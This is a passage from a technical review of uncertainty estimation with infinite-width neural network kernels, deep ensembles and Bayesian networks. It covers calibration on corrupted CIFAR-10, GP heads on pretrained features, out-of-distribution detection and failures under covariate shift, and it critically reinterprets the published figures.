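Replacing the NNGP kernel with the NTK gave broadly similar results on these datasets and similar robustness on corrupted images. However, a GP with the NTK as its kernel differs from an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent. In the earlier two-input example, the ensemble had less than half the GP's variance. Adlam and colleagues specified the GP version for the UCI datasets but did not make clear which they used for images. Their NTK results are therefore weak evidence about the calibration of trained ensembles.

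### Corrupted images

The next table covers all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The last row repeats the benchmark's figures for ensembles of ten trained networks.

| Method | Median accuracy | Median NLL | Median Brier | Upper-quartile Brier | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 0.566 | 1.363 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Fully connected NNGP-R | 0.561 | 1.398 | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
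| Convolutional NNGP-R | 0.659 | 1.079 | 0.464 | 0.515 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Adlam and colleagues concluded that the convolutional kernel beat the other two on both accuracy and calibration. It was clearly best on accuracy, Brier score and NLL, but its median ECE was worse than the fully connected kernel's (0.046 against 0.039), and its upper-quartile ECE was slightly worse than both of the others. It had the best ECE only at the lower quartile (0.022). Its better Brier score and NLL therefore probably come mostly from its better accuracy.

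They also reported that the convolutional kernel outperformed every method in the 2019 benchmark under severe corruption. The upper quartiles support this, but at the median the deep ensemble had a slightly better ECE and a far better Brier score, so their broader claim in a caption that NNGP-R was significantly better than the benchmark's methods is too strong. The kernel also had lower accuracy to begin with, so it could lose less. It classified 68% of images correctly at the upper quartile of accuracy and 63% at the lower, well below what good networks reach on clean images.

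### Adding a Gaussian process to a trained network

To get higher accuracy, Adlam and colleagues applied NNGP regression to the features of a network that someone had already trained. In this model, NNGP-LL, the label is

$$y = f(g(x)) + \epsilon, \qquad f\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,K),$$

where $g$ is the pre-trained network without its final classification layer. They mainly used EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and kept its weights frozen. On top they put a fully connected kernel with several layers, which is fast to compute. The approach resembles a common practice in industry, where a company takes a large public model and fits a small classifier to its own data. It is not fully Bayesian, because it treats the features as known and puts all the uncertainty into the function applied to them.

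These are the medians over the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, with the upper quartile added for ECE:

| Method on EfficientNet-B3 | Accuracy | Brier score | NLL | ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer classifier | 0.802 | 0.351 | 1.517 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.802 | 0.281 | 0.612 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 0.812 | 0.331 | 1.411 | 0.154 | 0.243 |
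| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 0.813 | 0.265 | 0.569 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| NNGP-LL, 1,000 examples | 0.758 | 0.346 | 0.746 | 0.062 | 0.104 |
| NNGP-LL, all examples | 0.813 | 0.271 | 0.586 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 0.894 | 0.155 | 0.320 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| NNGP-LL on fine-tuned features | 0.896 | 0.153 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.046 |

NNGP-LL had a median ECE of 0.025, against 0.154 for the last-layer ensemble. Temperature scaling alone gave most of this improvement, cutting the ECE of a single classifier from 0.160 to 0.030. Ensembling the last layers barely helped, probably because all the members receive the same frozen features and so make similar mistakes. NNGP-LL improved on the temperature-scaled classifier mainly under heavy corruption, where its upper-quartile ECE was less than half as high.

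Adlam and colleagues wrote that NNGP-LL outperformed all the other last-layer methods. The combination of ensembling, dropout and temperature scaling had a slightly better median Brier score and NLL, but NNGP-LL did better on both measures at the lower and upper quartiles. Its overall lead is modest and is largest on the most corrupted images, and it needs one model instead of several.

Their claim that 1,000 training examples were enough to match the accuracy and calibration of ensembles is less well supported. With 1,000 examples, NNGP-LL was much better calibrated than the last-layer ensemble, but its accuracy was lower (0.758 against 0.812) and its Brier score was slightly worse. The combined baseline was better on every measure in the table. With 100 examples, the median ECE was 0.040, lower than with 1,000, but accuracy dropped to 0.674, so the lower ECE again doesn't indicate a more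 useful classifier.

Fine-tuning every weight of EfficientNet-B3 on CIFAR-10 made a bigger difference than any choice of last layer. The fine-tuned network had a median accuracy of 0.894 and the lowest median ECE in the study, 0.015, so ordinary gradient descent does not have to make a network overconfident, at least when it starts from good features. Putting a GP on the fine-tuned features raised the median ECE to 0.022 and worsened NLL. Under heavy corruption, the GP lowered ECE slightly, but NLL was still worse (0.868 against 0.730 at the upper quartile).

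### Comparison with full ensembles

All the ensembles on EfficientNet-B3 shared one set of features. For a fairer test, Adlam and colleagues trained five copies of a WideResNet, a large convolutional network, from different random initializations. Each reached about 94% accuracy on clean images.

| Method with WideResNet | Median accuracy | Median Brier | Median NLL | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
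|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.840 | 0.247 | 0.553 | 0.062 | 0.079 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.840 | 0.244 | 0.576 | 0.051 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.866 | 0.210 | 0.483 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| NNGP-LL, 1,000 examples | 0.821 | 0.257 | 0.599 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| NNGP-LL, all examples | 0.834 | 0.241 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 0.039 |

The ensemble did better on accuracy, Brier score and NLL, and NNGP-LL did better only on ECE, so the ensemble gave better probabilities overall. Its high ECE may reflect too little confidence. The researchers trained the networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to lower confidence, and averaging five networks lowers it further. Temperature scaling would be the natural fix, but they did not report it for the ensemble.

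The good result with 1,000 examples is also less impressive than it looks, because only the GP was limited to 1,000 labels. The WideResNet beneath it had learned its features from the CIFAR-10 training set.

### How much does the neural kernel contribute?

In a supplementary test, Adlam and colleagues replaced the neural kernel on top of EfficientNet-B3 with an RBF kernel. The neural kernel did slightly better, but the benefits were very similar. Most of NNGP-LL's good calibration therefore seems to come from the pre-trained features and from GP regression in general, and little from the implicit prior of a wide network. NNGP-LL may still be useful, but its success is weak evidence that neural priors produce good uncertainty estimates.

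On raw images, too, the fully connected kernel performed about as well as the RBF kernel, and only the convolutional kernel was clearly more accurate. When Adlam and colleagues took features from earlier layers of EfficientNet-B3, which still preserve the layout of the image, kernels with convolution or self-attention could perform better and were more robust to corruption. A neural prior seems to help when its architecture matches some structure in the data. The final features of a trained network have no spatial layout, and the RBF kernel, which assumes only that the function is smooth, works almost as well on them.

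### The cost of exact inference

Factorizing the kernel matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Computing the matrix is also slow for strong convolutional kernels. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* that the Myrtle kernel, which comes from a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling, takes around 300 GPU hours to compute for CIFAR-10. An RBF kernel takes less than one GPU minute, but its error rate is around 40%, compared with about 10% for Myrtle.

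The 2023 team spread the computation over many machines and replaced the factorization with conjugate gradients, a method that improves an approximate solution step by step. They reached five million examples, for which the kernel alone took up about 100 terabytes. Their best CIFAR-10 accuracy, 91.2%, came from a different run, on the original training set expanded twentyfold with altered copies of its images. A finite network with the Myrtle architecture had reached 96.0%.

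They measured accuracy and prediction error but not calibration, and they noted that computing test variances "involves additional challenges". One difficulty is that the variance requires solving a large linear system for every test image, while the posterior mean requires only one per class, after which predictions take little compute. For 10,000 test images, that means solving 10,000 systems instead of ten. It is therefore still unknown whether the good calibration found in 2020 holds at this scale.

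### Kernels from trained networks

Several groups in 2026 took the kernel from a trained finite network instead of using the infinite limit. One option is the tangent kernel $\Theta$, computed from the trained network's gradients. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) explains that if the weights fluctuate randomly with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the output at $x$ fluctuates with variance of about $\sigma_\theta^2\,\Theta(x,x)$. The other option is to use the inner product of two inputs' features, taken just before the last layer, as their covariance. Both kernels depend on what the network has learned, so they no longer describe its implicit prior.

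The last-layer kernel takes much less compute than the tangent kernel, but many researchers expected it to give worse uncertainty estimates because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared the two on regression, classification and language tasks and found they performed about equally well. In theory, the tangent kernel has an advantage in randomly initialized networks when the examples far outnumber the units in a layer, but in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. The result is reassuring for methods like NNGP-LL, which also leave out uncertainty about the features. But it only covers small changes around one trained network, while a deep ensemble can include networks that learned quite different features.

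Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, applied the tangent kernel to networks that predict the forces between atoms. For each arrangement of atoms, they computed the gradient $\varphi(x)$ of the predicted energy with respect to the network's weights and defined the uncertainty as

$$U(x) = \lambda\,\varphi(x)^{\top}\big(F+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\varphi(x),$$

where $F$ is the sum of $\varphi\varphi^{\top}$ over the training examples. This equals the posterior variance of a GP with the tangent kernel and noise variance $\lambda$. The size of $F$ depends on the length of the gradient instead of the number of examples, and a random projection shortened the gradients to between 128 and 2,048 numbers, so the cubic cost in the size of the dataset disappears.

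On simulated small molecules, the uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.683 with the actual force errors, against 0.642 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.348 for dropout. Ananth and Yue then used it to choose which arrangements to label next. Because a GP's variance doesn't depend on the targets, they could update it after each choice without waiting for the label or retraining the network. On a dataset of chemical reactions, the method needed about 450 labelled arrangements to reach the same force error as the ensemble did with nearly 1,000, and a full cycle ran 2.57 times as fast. However, an ensemble of three is a fairly weak baseline, and the researchers did not test methods that explicitly choose a varied set of examples.

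The scale of such uncertainties usually needs correcting. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez, 2026) applied a last-layer kernel to four AI weather models and found that the uncorrected 90% intervals typically covered far fewer than 90% of outcomes, for example 50%. After a scaling factor was fitted, the intervals for temperature covered 89–91%. Scaling cannot improve how well the uncertainties rank forecasts from easy to hard, and even for the model with the best ranking, the correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.25 to 0.33.

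## Do these models recognize unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns every image to one of ten classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. Ideally it would have low confidence on such an image, so that a user could ignore predictions below a chosen confidence threshold. Adlam and colleagues tested their classifiers on two sets of images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in a hundred other classes.

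NNGP-C, the Bayesian classifier based on an infinitely wide network, was much less confident on both datasets. Its convolutional version had a mean confidence of 0.463 on SVHN and 0.474 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.718 and 0.812 for the trained convolutional network. Tuning all of the trained network's settings from scratch raised its confidence to 0.794 and 0.847. Lower confidence is better here because every answer on these images is wrong, but NNGP-C was still far above the 0.1 of a uniform guess.

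### Low confidence is not yet detection

A model may have low confidence on unfamiliar images only because it has low confidence on all images. The usual detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A classifier that gave 95% confidence to every familiar image and 90% to every unfamiliar one would score 1, even if it was very overconfident.

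Adlam and colleagues did not report AUROC or the mean confidence on familiar images. However, their other figures limit what that confidence could have been. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in ECE, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than it:

$$\big|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\big| \le \text{ECE}.$$

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional NNGP-C had an accuracy of 0.609 and an ECE of 0.031, so its mean confidence was between 0.578 and 0.640. For the trained networks, the table gives only the upper limit, which equals their mean confidence if they were overconfident at every confidence level.

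| Classifier | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Drop on SVHN | Drop on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | at most 0.696 | at most 0.159 | at most 0.045 |
| Fully connected NNGP-C | 0.446–0.590 | 0.111–0.255 | 0.048–0.192 |
| Convolutional network | at most 0.859 | at most 0.141 | at most 0.047 |
| Convolutional network, fully tuned | at most 0.897 | at most 0.103 | at most 0.050 |
| Convolutional NNGP-C | 0.578–0.640 | 0.115–0.177 | 0.104–0.166 |

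On house numbers, the convolutional NNGP-C's confidence fell about as much as that of the network with the same settings, so its low confidence there mostly reflects general caution. On CIFAR-100, its confidence fell at least twice as much as either convolutional network's. This larger drop is better evidence that it responds to unfamiliar images, though a larger drop in mean confidence doesn't guarantee a better AUROC. NNGP-C gets 39% of familiar images wrong, so to be well calibrated it must give many of them low confidence, and those may be hard to tell apart from house numbers by confidence.

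In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reported detection scores for a Bayesian network on these datasets. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weights by simulating a particle that moves over the posterior. The network had 20 convolutional layers of ordinary width and was trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They drew 720 samples from three independent chains on 512 of Google's TPU chips, which took as much computation as tens of millions of ordinary passes through the data. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check, so this is probably about as close to exact inference as anyone had come for such a network.

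With confidence as the score, the Bayesian network had an AUROC of 0.857 against CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against SVHN, a set of house-number images. An ensemble of 50 ordinary networks scored 0.853 on both. A method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class, scored 0.882 and 0.991. The Bayesian network was slightly better than the ensemble but far behind the specialized method on SVHN.

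### Variance that ignores distance

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argued in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee that a network will recognize unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers had expected Bayesian networks to be good at this because the functions that fit the training data should disagree elsewhere. Whether uncertainty grows away from the data depends on the prior. For example, if the prior allows only two functions and they differ at every input, a single noiseless observation is enough to tell which one is right, and no uncertainty remains at any other input.

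The RBF kernel does have this property. The formula for the posterior variance can be rewritten as

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = K(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,K(x_*,x_i),$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the new input and the training inputs. With an RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere, and the second goes to zero as $x_*$ moves away from the data. After one noiseless observation, 63% of the prior variance remains at a distance of one length scale (the distance over which the kernel falls off) and 98% at two. D'Angelo and Henning compared this to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on each training point and adding them up. Roughly speaking, the variance is high wherever inputs are rare.

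The kernels of common neural networks lack both properties. With ReLU units, the prior variance grows with the length of the input, and the covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them instead of the distance. A network without biases is the clearest case. Multiplying its input by a positive number $c$ multiplies every hidden unit by $c$, and so the output too. Its kernel therefore satisfies $K(cx,x) = cK(x,x)$ and $K(cx,cx) = c^2K(x,x)$. After one noiseless observation at $x$, the variance at $cx$ is

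$$\sigma^2(cx) = c^2K(x,x) - \frac{\big(cK(x,x)\big)^2}{K(x,x)} = 0.$$

The model's predictions have zero variance at every positive multiple of the training input, even one a thousand times as long. The variance can also approach zero near the origin, where there may be no data. In the earlier example with two orthogonal inputs, the variance at the second input was 1.80. Shrinking that input to a tenth of its length reduces the variance to 0.018, although it is still far from the training point.

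Biases weaken this effect. Adlam and colleagues gave the biases of their fully connected NNGP-C a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. In the same one-layer example, the variance at $2x$ is then between 0.02 and 0.39, against a prior variance of just over 8. This certainty may be harmless for images, because doubling the pixel values only raises the contrast if they are centred on zero, and that shouldn't change the label. The broader concern is that the variance is a poor measure of how unusual an input is.

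### Tests on toy data and handwritten digits

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two clusters in the plane and treated the task as regression so they could compute the posterior exactly. With an RBF kernel, the standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, it was also low in places without data. When they sampled finite networks with HMC, the pattern resembled that of the infinite network even at moderate widths. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or the gap between the rings.

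An earlier workshop paper by Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, reached the same conclusion from similar experiments. Henning and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence came only from low-dimensional problems.

The longer paper added a test on images, and its results are much kinder to neural kernels. D'Angelo and Henning split the handwritten digits of MNIST into five pairs, such as 0 and 1. They fitted a GP to 1,000 images of one pair and used its standard deviation to detect either the other digits or pictures of clothing. These are averages over the five pairs:

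| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine network, $\sigma_w^2 = 10$ | 99.5% | 0.885 | 0.988 |

The ReLU kernel detected unfamiliar images about as well as the RBF kernel, and slightly better on pictures of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explained that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some pictures of clothing were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no length scale could separate them all. The RBF kernel's advantage on two-dimensional data is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on photographs.

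They still had reason to distrust the ReLU kernel. When they searched flat slices through the space of images for the points of lowest uncertainty, the images they found barely looked like digits. A benchmark against two chosen datasets can miss this kind of failure because it leaves out far more unfamiliar images than it includes.

The cosine network in the table is one of their proposed remedies. Replacing ReLU with a cosine gives a kernel that is almost an RBF kernel plus a constant, except for inputs near the origin. With two-dimensional inputs, this made uncertainty rise away from the data, as desired, both in the infinite limit and in finite networks. It made little difference on digits, for the same reason that the RBF kernel did not help.

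### Disagreement and softmax confidence

These experiments measured how much the possible functions disagree, whereas Adlam and colleagues measured softmax confidence, which can behave quite differently. In the one-point regression example, the observation fixes the function's value exactly, so no uncertainty is left to grow along the line. A class label only makes some scores more likely than others, so NNGP-C's scores remain uncertain even on its training images.

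Suppose again that there are no biases, and that 70% of the functions in NNGP-C's posterior rank "frog" first for some image. As the image's contrast rises, each function's scores grow in proportion, until it assigns nearly 100% probability to its top-ranked class. NNGP-C averages over these functions, so its confidence in "frog" approaches 70%, whereas a single trained network's confidence would approach 100%. Averaging thus limits overconfidence far from the data, but it does not bring confidence down towards a uniform guess.

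D'Angelo and Henning checked whether the problem is limited to regression by repeating the two-cluster experiment as a classification task, using HMC on small finite networks. ReLU networks again showed little disagreement in some empty regions, in both the raw scores and the resulting probabilities. This is weak evidence about a convolutional NNGP-C on photographs, because the ReLU network had only five hidden units and the inputs had only two dimensions.

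They also argued that good detection may conflict with good generalization. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel for periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its predictions stayed confident far outside the range of the data, where the RBF kernel's became uncertain. This confidence is justified if the function really is periodic. An input can therefore be unlike the training data without being hard to predict, and a prior designed to capture one of these properties may miss the other. House numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles have both properties, because no correct prediction exists for them.

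### Why finite Bayesian networks fail on corrupted images

Corrupted images, by contrast, still have a correct label, and the model should keep finding it. NNGP-C stayed fairly well calibrated on images with added fog, and NNGP-R, the exact regression version, did so across the whole corruption benchmark. Finite Bayesian networks did much worse. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network of Izmailov and colleagues classified 89.6% correctly, against 83.4% for a single ordinary network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. Its average accuracy on the corrupted images was 70.9%, no better than the single network's (71.0%) and well below the ensemble's (77.0%). Under the strongest corruptions, it did worse than the single network.

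Two of the same researchers and two new colleagues traced the cause in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021). Under strong pixelation, their most striking case, the 20-layer Bayesian network got 44% of images right, while the ordinary one got 69%.

Their explanation starts from the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so the data provide no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random weight there. When noise brightens the corner of a test image, those random weights affect the later layers and make the prediction worse. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weights to zero, so noise in those pixels doesn't affect the prediction.

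The same thing happens along any direction in which the training images don't vary. If a weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image, the data can't determine the corresponding combination of first-layer weights. For convolutional layers, the condition applies to small patches instead of whole images. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least. The Bayesian network's accuracy dropped, while the ordinary network's hardly changed. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

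They then designed a prior to fix the problem. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights along directions in which the training inputs never vary now start close to zero and stay there. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many but not all corruptions.

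Several differences could reconcile these findings with the good results of 2020:

- **Regression.** In GP regression, the posterior mean is also the single most probable function, so averaging cannot make the predictions worse than that function's. Izmailov and colleagues noted that such models typically escape the problem, which covers NNGP-R. NNGP-C probably escapes much of it too. Its ten classes share one kernel, so an unfamiliar pattern of pixels adds the same amount of spread to all ten scores, which lowers confidence without favouring a particular wrong class.
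- **Accuracy and calibration.** The failures were mainly in accuracy. In the second paper's small convolutional networks, Bayesian inference gave better ECE and log-likelihood under corruption than ordinary training on average, though much worse than ensembles when the corruption was strong. Under the strongest pixelation and one kind of noise, it lost to ordinary training on both.
- **Baselines.** The protection against noise comes mainly from the weight penalty. Without one, weights that the data do not affect stay at their random initial values. Adlam and colleagues listed no such penalty, so their trained networks may have had the same weakness as a Bayesian network.
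- **Corruptions.** On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks were most vulnerable to noise and blur, and Adlam and colleagues tested NNGP-C only on fog.

The HMC experiments also help test whether overconfidence comes from the prior or from training. On clean images, the Bayesian network was slightly underconfident, while the same architecture with ordinary training was very overconfident. This result, from a network of ordinary width, supports Adlam and colleagues' conclusion that the prior does not cause the overconfidence. But the ensemble of 50 ordinary networks was among the best calibrated methods, so averaging over several trained networks may be enough to remove most of the overconfidence.

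### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Because ensembles need much less computation than HMC, researchers often treat the disagreement among their members as an estimate of Bayesian uncertainty. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, showed that this interpretation is valid only under restrictive assumptions. They studied regression models with more random features ($D$) than training examples ($N$). These features are like the hidden units of a network whose first layer stays fixed. Each ensemble member draws its own features and fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights.

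If the features are jointly Gaussian across inputs, the variance among members is

$$\text{Var}\big[f(x_*)\big] = \sigma^2(x_*)\,\frac{y^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}y}{D-N-1},$$

where $\sigma^2(x_*)$ is the noiseless GP posterior variance. The ensemble then ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar exactly as the GP does. But the size of its variance depends on the targets, and it shrinks to zero as the models get wider, because these members have no random initial function to preserve. Dern and colleagues concluded that the variance measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, which is not uncertainty in the usual sense.

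The features of real networks are not Gaussian; a ReLU feature, for instance, is never negative. An ensemble's variance therefore need not be proportional to the GP's, and the ensemble may rank inputs differently. Where the GP's variance is too low, an ensemble's can be too. For example, if ReLU networks without biases all fit the same training point exactly, they also give the same output as each other at every positive multiple of that point.
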